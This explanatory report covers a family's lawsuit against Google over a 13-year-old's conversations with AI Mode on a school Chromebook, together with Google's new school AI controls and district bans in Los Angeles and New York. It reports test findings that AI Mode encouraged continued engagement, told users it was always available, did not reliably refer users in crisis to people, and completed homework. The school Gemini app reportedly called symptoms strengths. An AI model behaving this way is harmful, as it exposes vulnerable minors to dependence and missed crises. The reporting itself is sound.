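Common Sense Media did find some behaviour that could matter more over time. AI Mode reliably turned down romantic approaches and often steered lonely users towards other people, but it kept suggesting more things to talk about and told users that it was always available. After a user disclosed a crisis, it did not regularly hand them over to a person or make them stop chatting. The Gemini app, which Emma's school had blocked, already tries to hand users over to human help in that situation.

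This finding best fits the family's account of a girl who asked the AI how to stop talking to it. It makes their story more believable, but it doesn't show how the AI replied to Emma or whether she would have become ill without the AI. To decide those questions, a court would need her complete conversations with the AI and evidence about the rest of her life that winter.

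## What the missing off switch means for the family's legal claims

Emma's parents are suing Google LLC and its parent company, Alphabet. Several of their claims rest partly on the school having no setting to turn off the AI in Search. A court will examine Emma's conversations with the AI only if the family's claims survive the early stages of the case.

### Where the case stands

Sources give either 2 or 4 November 2026 as the date the parents filed the suit. EdTech Law Center, one of the family's two law firms, and Daily Pioneer's *Google faces lawsuits from parents of 13-year-old* both give 4 November. Bot Mutiny gives 2 November, and AFP's report and the New York Times story on Slashdot both say Monday, which was 2 November. Bot Mutiny lists the case as number 26CV507724 in Santa Clara County Superior Court in California.

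The earlier date is almost certainly right. The lawyers announced the suit on 4 November, and the file name of the complaint they posted online includes that date and "Dkt-001-1", which is how federal courts number the first attachment to the first document in a case. So the lawyers probably posted the federal court's copy of a complaint they had filed in state court two days earlier.

This fits Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, which reports that the case was removed to a California federal court on Wednesday, evidently 4 November. Only defendants can remove a case from state to federal court, so Google's side must have acted within two days. The speed may have been deliberate, because Google's home state is California. If a case belongs in federal court only because the two sides come from different states, a company generally can't remove it from its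 home state's courts once the plaintiff has formally served the papers. The family could ask the judge to send the case back, but they had only 30 days, until 4 December, to raise this kind of objection.

The removal is the latest step in the press reports, which don't mention an answer from Google, a motion to dismiss or a ruling. The Texas class action that EdTech Law Center joined on 1 December is a separate case. Parents from eight states are seeking only an order to "eliminate" Gemini from Google's education products, not money, according to the AP story in News 12's *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026).

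Emma's complaint has eight claims. Two are for strict liability, under which a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful. Three are for negligence, and the other three are for fraudulent concealment, negligent infliction of emotional distress and breaking California's companion chatbot law.

The judge may first have to decide which state's law applies. California law is more favorable to the family, but Emma lives in North Carolina, where a statute rules out strict liability in product cases. If that statute applies, the family will lose both strict liability claims and have to prove that Google was careless.

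### Design defect

California has two tests for a defective design. Under one, the family must show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the other, they must show that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, and Google must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A jury applying the second test can consider whether a safer design was feasible.

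The missing switch helps the family most on the question of whether Google could feasibly have offered one. Google had already built a switch for the Gemini app, so it knew how to let a school turn off a chatbot. Google could respond by repeating its executive's argument that search and AI are too closely integrated to separate. That argument is more convincing for AI Overviews than for AI Mode, which has its own tab.

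A family can usually only guess whether anyone would have used a safety control that didn't exist. Emma's school had already blocked Gemini and ChatGPT, so it would probably have switched off AI Mode too if it had known about the feature. That also helps show that a switch would have made a difference. Google could still argue that the school wanted to prevent cheating and would have left AI Mode on as a research tool.

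A bigger obstacle is whether an AI's answers count as a product. In May 2026, Google asked a court to dismiss a suit by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, arguing that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability claims, according to the legal news service Mealey's in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, killed himself after two months of conversations with Gemini, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026).

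If Google makes the same argument against Emma's parents, they can reply that the switch was missing no matter what the AI wrote. A federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in May 2025, in a suit against Google and the chatbot company Character.AI, when she allowed product claims that concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. But Emma's parents still need the AI's words to make their case, because the missing switch harmed her only if the conversations did.

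Google might also rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people publish on them. In July 2026 a judge said she would probably use Section 230 to dismiss another suit over the design of Google's school Chromebooks, as Dinzeo (2026) reported in *Google likely to dodge US design defect lawsuit aimed at ed-tech tools*. That suit accused Google of exposing children to harmful content. Section 230 fits Emma's case less well because Google's own model wrote the answers, though AI Mode draws on other people's web pages.

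### Failure to warn

The strict liability version of this claim requires the family to prove that Google's product had risks that were known or knowable at the time, that ordinary users would not have recognised them, and that the lack of an adequate warning contributed to Emma's harm. The negligence version requires them to show that a reasonably careful company would have given a warning.

A warning was more important because schools had no switch for AI in Search. A school that had turned off the Gemini app had good reason to think it had dealt with Google's chatbot, and it would have told any parent who asked the same thing. Google could have corrected that belief with one sentence next to the Gemini app's switch.

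Google could argue that a warning would have achieved little, since the school had no simple way to act on it. That might be true of a warning to the school, which would have had to give up Search or find the workaround in the browser. The argument is much weaker for a warning to the parents. If they had known that a chatbot was available on the Chromebook, they could have talked to Emma about it, looked at what she was typing or taken the laptop away at night.

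The parties may also dispute whom Google had to warn. Google deals mainly with schools and could argue that informing parents was the school's job. It would then have to show that it had given the school the relevant information, which is easier for AI Overviews than for AI Mode.

### Negligence and the early release

To prove negligence, the family must show that Google owed Emma a duty of care, that it did not take reasonable care and that this caused her harm. Failing to provide an off switch could itself be a lack of reasonable care. Without one, schools also could not choose which model their students used. When Google made Gemini 3 Flash the default in AI Mode in December 2025, administrators had no Google setting to keep students off it until someone had tested it on children.

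The family says Google's leaders knew this was a risk. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint alleges that chief executive Sundar Pichai and co-founder Sergey Brin ordered staff to build Gemini into products across Google, and that the company released Gemini 3 Flash months ahead of schedule. The lawyers say both men knew the model was dangerous but rushed it out when Google wanted to gain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic.

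Little public evidence shows what the two men knew. The lawyers point to KORA's poor safety scores for the model, but KORA is an outside group and presumably tested it only after the release. To prove knowledge, the family would need internal material such as Google's own safety tests or messages warning the executives. Whether Google skipped or ignored safety work to meet the new date matters much more than the early release, which isn't careless in itself.

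Neither executive is a defendant, but their role could affect how much Google pays. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud. For a company to owe them, an officer, director or managing agent must have been personally involved in the conduct or approved it.

The emotional distress claim adds little here, because California treats it as a form of negligence.

### Fraudulent concealment

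For this claim, the family must prove that Google hid an important fact it had a duty to disclose, that it meant to deceive, and that they would have acted differently had they known. Silence alone is usually not enough, but a company that discloses only part of the truth can have a duty to disclose the rest.

The family could argue that the Gemini switch was a half-truth of this kind, because a Gemini model kept answering students in Search after a school had turned "Gemini" off. Google's help pages partly support this argument. The age rules for schools did not mention AI Mode, and the page on the "Search and Assistant" setting did not originally say that AI Overviews would stay on. If Google added that statement after March 2026, the school could not have learned this from the page while Emma was using the AI.

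But Google had told administrators about AI Overviews in December 2024, and AI Mode was visible on the search page. The gap in the help page could also be an oversight. The allegation that Google suppresses students' chat records may be more useful to the family, since it accuses Google of withholding something from schools and parents that it gave to other customers.

The claim that Google misled the family is probably the hardest to prove. Federal courts require plaintiffs who allege fraud to give specifics, such as who misled whom, when and how. The school is also more likely than the parents to have read Google's instructions, so the family may have to show that Google misled them by misleading the school.

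### Is AI Mode a companion chatbot?

California's companion chatbot law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. It therefore doesn't cover Emma's first conversations in the autumn or the start of her heavy use in December, but it was in force during the worst of the alleged events.

Section 22601, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". This includes having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. AI Overviews alone almost certainly don't qualify, because each is a single summary.

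AI Mode is a closer case. It holds conversations in ordinary language, and in Common Sense Media's tests it told users it was always available. Google could answer that in the same tests it often steered lonely users towards other people. But the definition depends on what a chatbot is capable of, so Google can't avoid the definition just by saying it built AI Mode for finding information.

The family's case could be weaker if AI Mode did not retain Emma's conversations, because a chatbot that starts afresh each time may not be able to "sustain a relationship". Google's help page suggests that some school accounts could not resume earlier AI Mode conversations, and the family's own complaint about missing chat histories might also help Google. However, Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that California's definition, unlike New York's,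 does not mention whether a chatbot retains a user's history. Emma allegedly kept returning to the AI for months, even if it did not retain her earlier conversations.

The law has three exclusions. Two cover certain video game characters and voice-controlled speakers, which are irrelevant here. The third covers bots used *only* for certain purposes, including customer service, internal research and "productivity and analysis related to source information". That last purpose sounds a lot like a search engine's. But in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*, the law firm Crowell & Moring stresses the word "only" and says the wording leaves room for interpretation when a bot is also used for other purposes. A student who discusses her family and her despair with AI Mode is not using it only to analyse sources.

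Others also read the law broadly. CalMatters (2025) reported that it would apply to ChatGPT, which is a general assistant too. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims says that "utility-focused" bots are exempt, but that if a bot falls outside the exemptions, its purpose does not settle whether the law covers it. Based on the wording alone, AI Mode probably counts as a companion chatbot, though a judge could reasonably decide that lawmakers did not have a search engine in mind.

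Even then, the family would have to show that Google broke the law, which doesn't require companies to let schools disable a chatbot or to alert parents when a child is in danger. The law does require companies to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content that includes referring users to crisis services when they express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is talking to AI and, by default, remind them to take a break at least every three hours of continuing use.

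The family's strongest claim may be the one about break reminders. Google treats school accounts like Emma's as under 18 by default, so it would have trouble arguing that it didn't know she was a minor. Her sessions also allegedly ran late into the night, though the reports don't say whether she saw any reminders. Google's safeguards might satisfy the protocol requirement even if they sometimes failed.

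Emma's home state also matters. The law applies to companies that offer a companion chatbot "to a user in the state", which includes Google if AI Mode counts as a companion chatbot. Anyone injured by a violation can sue, and the law's text doesn't limit this right to Californians. But courts generally presume that a state's laws don't apply to events outside the state, so the family may need to connect the violation to decisions Google made in California.

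A successful plaintiff can get a court order, legal fees and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a court counted one missed reminder a day as a violation from 1 January to 17 March, the minimum damages would be $76,000. California enacted further limits on teenagers' use of chatbots in September 2026, six months after the alert about Emma (MLex, *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026).

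### Google's response and the open questions

Google spokesperson Jose Castaneda told AFP that the company was reviewing the claims and took the matter "very seriously". Google also says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to get around them. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, replied that Emma "was able to keep going back over and over and over again", so the safeguards were "obviously insufficient". Her repeated use doesn't prove this by itself, because a safeguard could have given her a crisis number each time without ending the conversation. The full chat records would show whether that happened.

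Google's reported statements do not address what caused Emma's illness. It could have begun for other reasons, and a child might turn to a chatbot because she is already unwell. The family has to show that the AI contributed substantially to the illness, but not that it was the only cause. The timing helps them, since Emma reportedly had no history of mental illness. They would still need medical evidence to separate the effect of the AI from everything else in her life.

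A California jury could also assign part of the fault to the school, even though the school is not a defendant and Google has not publicly blamed it. That would reduce what Google owes for Emma's suffering, but not for costs such as her medical bills. The school can point to the missing off switch if it is accused of choosing the wrong Google setting, but that does not explain why its safety alerts were still going to a former counsellor.

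## The school controls Google announced on 3 November 2026

On 3 November 2026, apparently the day after Emma's parents filed their suit, Google announced that it would let schools turn off Search. Chris Phillips, the vice president who runs its education business, published the plan in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (2026). The suit probably didn't prompt the announcement, because Google also launched a new Google Classroom feature that day and planned a school pilot for later that month, and it could hardly have prepared both in a day.

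### What will change, and when

The plan covers four products: the Gemini app, Gemini Notebook (an AI tool for studying a set of documents), the Gemini features in Classroom, and Google Search. All four will be "entirely off" for the school accounts of K–12 students (kindergarten to the end of high school) unless an administrator enables them, according to the passages of the post quoted in Schwartz's *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (2026).

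When a school turns off the existing "Search and Assistant" switch, students can still use a signed-out version of Search, which includes AI Overviews. Under the new plan, students at a school that refuses AI "will not have access to Search", Phillips told the New York Times. They will see a message from their school that Search is unavailable, according to McNeal's *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (2026).

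The block applies only to accounts that schools manage, so a student can still use Google on a personal account. Schools that leave Search off will keep Classroom, Docs, Sheets and Drive, as the educator David Ross explains in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* (2026).

Google hasn't explained how it will enforce the block. If the block depends on a student being signed in, a student might get around it by opening a Chrome incognito window, which doesn't sign the user in to Google. An administrator can disable incognito windows, but would need to know that students could use them to get around the block.

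Reports also differ on when the changes take effect. Slashdot's *Google Will Turn Off Search For Schools That Reject AI* (2026), summarising the Times, gives early 2027, while LA School Report's *New AI 'Ultimatum' Sparks Concern Over Google's Power in California Schools* (2026) gives January. According to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Put Search and Gemini Behind School Admin Controls* (2026), Google has not set an effective date, so the timing can't be stated more precisely than early 2027. Google promised schools more details "in the coming months", before the changes take effect.

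Schools will need those details because the change will probably come in the middle of the school year. Google's wording implies that Search will be turned off for every K–12 student account unless an administrator acts first. If an administrator misses the notice, the school may learn of the change only when a class can't use Search.

A school that turns Search on will reportedly choose between two versions. Al Landes, in an article quoted in Tsai's *Google Ties Search in Schools to Gemini* (2026), describes one as "a consumer-style experience" with AI Overviews and AI chat. In the other, Ross writes, Guided Learning replaces open-ended chat. Guided Learning is Google's teaching version of its AI, meant to lead a student through a problem without simply giving the answer.

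This choice comes from press reports about Google's plans, and the settings administrators eventually get could differ. *Accept AI or Lose Search?* (Sunny K S, 2026) also notes that the reported choice is clearer than the final settings.

Guided Learning in Search was due to start before the controls. Google planned to pilot it in "select U.S. schools" in November and expand it to other districts over the following months, so some students may get it before their schools get the new off switch.

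### Can a school keep Search without turning on the Gemini app?

A school can turn off Gemini and keep Google Search, although some of the first reports suggested otherwise. AppleInsider's *If schools turn off Google's AI, Search dies with it* (2026) said that "rejecting Gemini also means cutting off student access to Google Search". The first version of the Associated Press story, Ortutay's *Google will cut off search access for students at schools that reject AI tools* (2026), said that opting out of AI tools would mean losing Search, and listed Google's AI features as Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Gemini in Classroom. An administrator who read either report could reasonably have concluded that students needed access to a chatbot to use Search.

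Google corrected this impression the same day. It said administrators could enable Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search independently, according to the New York news site FingerLakes1's *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026). Ortutay's updated story also says schools can turn each tool on or off individually. Google's original post is consistent with this, since it lists the products separately without making any of them depend on another.

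A school can't turn on Search without AI, because Google has announced no version that shows only ordinary results. A school can therefore keep Search if it rejects only the Gemini app, but not if it rejects all generative AI.

AppleInsider's sentence is wrong about the Gemini app but closer to the truth about the Gemini models, which will still answer students in Search.

Google told the technology site Ars Technica that its policy had not changed, and FingerLakes1 considers it too broad to call Google's correction a retreat, as some coverage did. On 1 December, Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*, reported that schools still had to choose between Search with AI and no Google Search at all. A week later, Altavena (2026), in *A big fight over a little box of text*, called this condition an ultimatum and reported that software companies were competing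 to sell schools a way around it.

### The August rollout that Google is reversing

The plan undoes a Gemini default that Google had introduced less than three months earlier, in August 2026, when it opened a Gemini tab in Classroom to students of all ages. Students could use the tab to turn course materials into flashcards, make practice quizzes, generate images and get help with maths and writing assignments, according to *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026).

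The tab appeared only in districts that had already given students the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook. If a district had switched Gemini off for students, it stayed off.

Schools had been able to give the Gemini app to students of any age since June 2025. Ortutay's account is therefore too broad when it says that, until August, Google let schools turn Gemini on only for students aged 18 or older. According to Common Sense Media, that age limit applied to the default for Gemini in Classroom, which Google changed in August.

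Google had published its plan in June 2026 and argued that this gave schools time to prepare. It also pointed out that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. But several administrators told the Times they had learned of the change only after it happened. Jiang reports that Michael Martin, principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, learned of it from a news story.

Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, told Jiang that schools normally take time to weigh a new technology before adopting it. Schools instead learned from the August change that they must respond "whenever the tech industry decides we have to deal with it". A blog post in June is also easy to miss because many American schools are closing for the summer.

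Google's default was unusual. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, is off by default for school students, and an administrator can turn it on only for those aged 13 or older. OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers runs on personal accounts, not school ones, and Anthropic bars minors from using its chatbot, Claude. Making Gemini opt-in will bring Google closer to Microsoft's practice.

However, Common Sense Media reports that Google's new settings for search history and personalised recommendations are on by default, even for under-18 school accounts, and use students' saved activity and location data. Schools therefore still have to watch for settings they may want to turn off.

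The August rollout and its reversal would have made little difference at Emma's school. The school had blocked the Gemini app, so the tab would have appeared in her Classroom only if the school had allowed Gemini Notebook. Her family says she found AI Mode almost a year before the rollout. The control over Search is the part of the plan that matters for a school like hers.

### How Guided Learning works

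Google first offered Guided Learning in the Gemini app. On 3 November it brought the feature to Classroom worldwide, letting teachers assign AI-guided activities and follow each student's progress, according to Radar Digital's *Google will block Search in schools that refuse AI* (2026).

When Google's systems detect that a student is looking for "certain types of homework help", Search takes the student through the topic or problem step by step. Google gives the examples of a student who pastes in a complex physics problem and one who asks for help writing a book report. Both would see prompts that help them think through the work rather than going straight to the answer.

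Suppose a student asks for a five-paragraph essay on the causes of the War of 1812. AI Mode would normally write the essay. Guided Learning might instead ask what she already knows about British ships stopping American ones, explain what she is missing, and ask her to suggest an opening sentence, leaving her to write the essay herself.

This works only if Google recognises the request as homework. The same student could ask why Britain seized American sailors, then who wanted to invade Canada, and then how the war affected trade. None of those questions looks like an assignment, and she could paste the answers together. A teacher might not be able to say exactly when she stopped researching and started cheating, so Google's software will probably struggle too.

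A teaching mode does little to stop students who want the answer if they can turn it off. Common Sense Media tested the school version of the Gemini app in January 2026 and found that students could easily switch out of its teaching mode, Guided Learning, and that the AI would write full essays or complete homework when asked.

Guided Learning in Search may be stricter. If Ross is right that it replaces open-ended chat, the school would choose the mode and the student might have no way to leave it. But Google would also need to stop the AI from writing the essay when a student insists. Common Sense Media's review came ten months before Google announced the Search version, so it can't show whether Google has fixed this.

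Even a flawed version would probably do less homework than the current AI Mode in Search, which completed all 180 assignments in Common Sense Media's tests. Google's pilot should show teachers roughly how much better it is.

### What a 13-year-old would see at a school like Emma's

The table shows what a student would see under each choice Google has reportedly planned, assuming the school still blocks ChatGPT and leaves the Gemini app off.

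| School's choice | Ordinary results | If she asks for a history essay | If she writes about stress or self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search off | No | A message that Search is unavailable | The same message |
| Search with Guided Learning | Presumably | Step-by-step help, if Google recognises the request as homework | Not yet known |
| Search with full AI | Yes | An AI Overview, or a finished essay from AI Mode | Replies from AI Overviews or AI Mode |

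With Search off, Emma could not have come across AI Mode in her search results, but she would also have lost the ordinary results. According to the complaint, the Chromebook was her only way to reach Google's AI, so this setting would have closed the route her parents describe.

Emma's school probably would not have chosen to turn Search off. It blocked Gemini and ChatGPT but left Search open, which suggests that it wanted students to be able to look things up. Most schools in that position would turn Search back on, perhaps on the first day.

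The new default could still have helped, because someone at the school would have had to make a decision. In autumn 2025, AI Mode reached Emma's account without anyone at her school turning it on. Under the new plan, an administrator will have to enable Search and reportedly choose between two versions of it, both with AI. In doing so, the administrator would probably learn that blocking the Gemini app does not keep students away from Google's AI. The school would then be more likely to give a complete answer to parents who asked whether their children could use a chatbot at school.

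With full AI, a student would have much the same access that Emma allegedly had, though the model would probably be newer and might respond better to a child in distress. Otherwise, the main difference is that the school would have chosen to allow this access, so it would be harder to blame Google alone for the missing off switch.

Guided Learning is the hardest choice to judge. It would have changed how the AI answered Emma's early questions, which were reportedly mostly about schoolwork, but its effect once she began writing about her personal life is less clear.

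When a student sends a personal message, Google could show only ordinary search results, let the AI continue the conversation as a tutor, or send the student to the usual AI Mode. If Google had shown only search results, Emma would have had no conversation to return to every night. Ross's account suggests that students would not get the usual AI Mode, but Google's own description of Guided Learning in Search covers only homework. Until Google explains what happens to messages that aren't about homework, a school can't know whether this version would protect a student like Emma.

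A school may also want different settings for different ages. A district could give full AI to its oldest students and Guided Learning to its seventh graders if the new Search control can be set separately for each group of students, as many of Google's settings already can. Google has not yet confirmed that this will be possible.

### How Guided Learning might handle distress

The closest thing to a precedent is the Gemini app for schools, which Common Sense Media tested on 13 mental health topics. It found that the app missed signs of psychosis, mania and ADHD, and sometimes described symptoms as strengths, calling them "trusting your gut" or a "superpower". The app also treated a sixth grader and a high school senior the same way.

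According to Common Sense Media, school administrators who turn on the Gemini app cannot stop students from using it to discuss personal or emotional problems. If Google builds Guided Learning in Search the same way, students could still confide in the AI even if their school chose this teaching version.

Guided Learning's tutoring style could also cause trouble outside schoolwork. Asking another question helps keep a student working on a physics problem, but a child describing how to hide her distress from her parents needs the AI to stop and direct her to a person. Common Sense Media had already criticised AI Mode for suggesting more things to talk about, and Guided Learning could make that worse unless Google designs it to recognise when to stop teaching.

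It is also unclear whether any adult would find out. Teachers can follow students' progress in the Guided Learning activities they assign in Classroom, but a child searching on her own is not doing one. Google has not announced a similar way for teachers to follow conversations in Search, or an alert to the school when a student appears to be in danger.

Google may not learn the answers to these questions from the pilot. It says the pilot is meant to gather and incorporate feedback from educators, who will mostly see how the AI handles schoolwork. Conversations like the ones Emma allegedly had are presumably rare and may take months to develop, so a short pilot in a few schools could miss them. Google could learn more by running the kind of crisis tests that Common Sense Media used, including long conversations that begin with homework. If it published the results before the new controls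 arrive, schools could use them to choose a version of Search.

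## How Los Angeles and New York schools have restricted AI

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI on 2 September 2026, two months before Google announced its new controls. Los Angeles later removed the AI from Google Search on students' devices without Google's help.

### New York: almost no AI before high school

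New York's one-year moratorium covers 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. In *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, New York City Public Schools bars software with student-facing generative AI in those grades and allows limited, guided use in high school. Some reports are less precise about which grades are covered. *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) first describes both Los Angeles and New York as pausing student use of generative AI, and only later limits New York's ban to elementary and middle schools. New York's ban on companion chatbots does apply to every grade, which may have added to the confusion.

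The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the district's enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). High school students get two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and its risks. Up to 50,000 of them can also join one of five pilots, in which a trained teacher supervises their use of an approved tool. For example, students can use Edia, a maths coaching program, for 20 minutes a week in class but never for homework.

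Students with disabilities keep the assistive technology in their education plans, and students learning English keep the tools they need. Students in career courses such as computer science can also use AI under a teacher's supervision. Staff can use AI to plan lessons but not to grade work or make decisions about students, and only qualified staff can provide counselling or crisis support. In April 2027, a group of parents, students, educators and experts will recommend what to do next.

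New York's March draft had been much more permissive. It sorted uses of AI by risk, using traffic-light colors, and put almost all student use under yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. After a backlash, Chancellor Kamar Samuels admitted that the draft had "missed the mark", according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

New York's policy doesn't mention Google Search. Read literally, its ban on software with student-facing generative AI covers a search page with AI Overviews, but the district doesn't tell schools what to do about them. The district reviews each tool for privacy and security before students can use it, but this review can easily miss AI that a company adds later.

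Google's planned controls are due in the middle of New York's moratorium and include no version of Search without AI, which will make this gap harder to ignore. Unless the district filters AI out of Search by other means, it will have to turn off Google Search for its younger students or make an exception to its own rule.

### Los Angeles: no AI for any student on district devices

Los Angeles Unified restricted student AI use in every grade. Blume (2026) reported in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* that senior administrators imposed the restrictions without a board vote, and that board members found out at the first meeting of their AI committee. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, thought the previous year's policy still applied. That policy let students aged 13 or older use approved AI tools after a lesson on digital citizenship.

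The district told K-12 Dive that the restriction covers the 2026–27 school year while the committee works on recommendations. Teachers can still use AI. The reports mention no student exceptions like those in New York.

The district enforces the ban with Lightspeed, a third-party filter that stops Chromebooks from opening any website or app it classifies as an AI tool. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the block also applies when a student signs in to a district profile on a personal device. The block therefore doesn't depend on the school's network and should work on a school Chromebook at home. A student who uses a personal device without the district profile can still open any chatbot.

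| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students covered | 2-K to grade 8, nearly 600,000 | All grades, about 378,000 |
| AI covered | Software with student-facing generative AI; companion chatbots in every grade | Generative AI on district devices |
| High school students | Two lessons, small supervised pilots and some career courses | No access on district devices |
| Exceptions for students | Disability, English learning, career courses | None reported |
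| Duration | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year |
| AI in Google Search | Not mentioned in the policy | AI Mode off since the start of the school year; AI Overviews off since mid-November |

### How Los Angeles took the AI out of Search

Lightspeed blocked AI tools in Los Angeles schools, but students could still reach the AI in Google Search, as at Emma's school. The district ended that access in two stages.

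Jack Kelanic, the district's chief information officer, told the AI committee that the district had disabled AI Mode on students' devices at the beginning of the school year. AI Overviews remained, and *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reported that the district at first simply told students not to interact with them. This was a weak solution because the summary is at the top of the page, so a student will probably have read it before deciding to ignore it.

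On Friday 13 November, members of the parent group Schools Beyond Screens LA spoke at a meeting of the AI committee. By Monday, students' Google searches no longer showed AI Overviews, Google's AI-written summaries. The group asked parents to film their children's laptop screens, and the clips showed search results without the summaries. The district, which had not announced the change, then confirmed that it had disabled them. Students had been able to see AI-written answers for more than ten weeks after the district said it had blocked generative AI.

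Merod reports that the district used a third-party app to block the summaries. Ortutay and colleagues call this likely, but don't name the app or give its price. Lightspeed is an obvious candidate because the district already uses it, but the district hasn't confirmed that it used Lightspeed for this. If it did, it may have paid for little more than staff time. A separate app could cost much more. Even a dollar per student would come to about $378,000 a year.

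The district had disabled AI Mode months earlier, so the app probably isn't what stopped it. That earlier step mattered more for a student like Emma, because her alleged conversations took place in AI Mode. Los Angeles hasn't explained how it disabled AI Mode, but it may have used a rule aimed at "udm=50", the marker in AI Mode's web address.

Los Angeles is the best evidence so far that a school can remove both AI features with an outside tool and keep the ordinary results, but that evidence is limited. Parents' clips can show that the summaries disappeared from some laptops, but not how often one still appears across half a million searches. The block also doesn't show how easily Google could offer Search without AI, because the tool may only be hiding a summary that Google has already generated.

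### How the block could fail

The district's filter has to recognise the AI Overview or the request that loads it, so if Google redesigned its search page, the summaries could return overnight. Someone in the district would then have to notice, and the filter's maker would have to fix it.

Students can also reach AI without typing in the search box. A CalMatters story on LAist describes a Los Angeles high school English teacher whose struggling students suddenly started getting A's on tests. He suspected cheating but couldn't tell how they did it until a student showed him Google Lens. Google had made this visual search tool easier to use in Chrome, where clicking a toolbar icon opens a bubble that students can move around the screen. A filter that removes the AI summary from the results page won't necessarily block Lens.

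Generative AI is also built into other software, including design tools such as Canva and some translation and read-aloud programs. Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, told Klein that turning it off for a whole school is very difficult, perhaps impossible. Lee thinks districts that announce a ban usually mean chatbots and tools that do students' work for them. By that narrower standard, Los Angeles has done most of what it set out to do on its own devices.

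The block on AI Overviews may also be short-lived, since the district calls it temporary. When Google's new controls arrive, the district will have to either turn on Google Search and keep filtering out the AI, or do without Search.

### Districts consider other search engines

Los Angeles was still reviewing Google's announcement the week after it was made, according to *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026). At the 13 November committee meeting, Gonez called the announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage". She said it was no coincidence that it came after the two largest districts had restricted AI. The order of events fits her view but doesn't prove Google's motive.

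Kelanic was calmer, but his remarks were probably more worrying for Google. He said the district wasn't tied to Google's products and could change its default search engine "literally overnight", and the audience applauded. KFI AM 640's *LAUSD Disables Google AI Overviews, Reviews Google Search* (2026) reported that by 18 November the district was evaluating whether Google Search itself supported learning. The district also planned to survey parents, students and staff about AI, according to Yu's *LAUSD wants to hear from parents* (2026).

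Districts can easily change the default search engine, but this only affects searches typed into the address bar. Students can still go to google.com unless the district blocks it. Ross points out that districts also need to check a replacement's AI features, privacy practices and compatibility with their other systems.

Chicago is trying both approaches. On 3 December, its chief information officer, Ed Wagner, told a school board committee that his office would update its filters that night, test them for a week and then block AI summaries in Google Search across the district. He said the district had also begun talking to other search providers, but named none (Kelleher, *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens*, 2026). Chicago had no AI moratorium at that point, although about half the candidates in November's school board election had signed a pledge for a three-year one (Stateline, *The country's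 two largest school districts have restricted AI for students*, 2026).

Fairfax County in Virginia has developed browser plug-ins that remove the summaries. Because a plug-in runs inside the browser, it can keep working when a student takes the Chromebook home, but a redesign of Google's page could break it as easily as it could break a filter.

Chicago's one-week test suggests that this kind of block isn't a huge project for a district with technical staff and an existing filter. It also makes Google's position a little awkward, because Google says it can't separate search from AI while several of its largest school customers are doing so on students' screens.

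### Schools that want students to use AI

Some educators think keeping AI away from students is the wrong goal. Michael Martin, the Plymouth High School principal, told Jiang that nearly all his students could already use AI on their phones. He cares about which of them are learning to use it.

However, Jiang reports that Gemini was off at Martin's school because teachers as a whole hadn't been trained to use it. Photographs with the same article show a social studies class trying the Gemini app for the first time on 28 August under their teacher's supervision, so the school had presumably allowed it for that class. A school that wants to teach with AI may therefore still need a reliable way to turn it off, so that it can choose when students use it.

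The school district in Cumberland County, North Carolina, trained principals, counsellors and teachers in AI over the summer. Shameka Joyner, a principal there, suggested that access should depend on a student's cognitive ability and academic skills as well as age. That is sensible for lessons, but it might not protect a student like Emma, who had top grades.

Julie Samuels, who heads the technology industry group Tech:NYC and serves on the city's advisory group, has also criticised New York's limits. She welcomed the career tools for high school students but wants students to have more than an hour a week with them. The evidence is mixed. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) notes that some studies have found that personalised AI tutors improve learning, while others have linked writing essays with AI to weaker critical thinking.

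These educators are mostly talking about AI that a teacher has chosen for a lesson. A school can want students to learn with AI and still want to remove a chatbot from the search page, where a 13-year-old can use it alone at midnight. That school would want to control classroom AI and the search chatbot separately, but Google's plan allows this only if the school gives up Search.

### What a small district can do

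Smaller districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington have also blocked or limited tools such as ChatGPT, Stateline reports. But Emma's school had blocked Gemini and ChatGPT too, and AI in Google Search still reached her. The same could easily happen in a small district that relies on Google's own controls.

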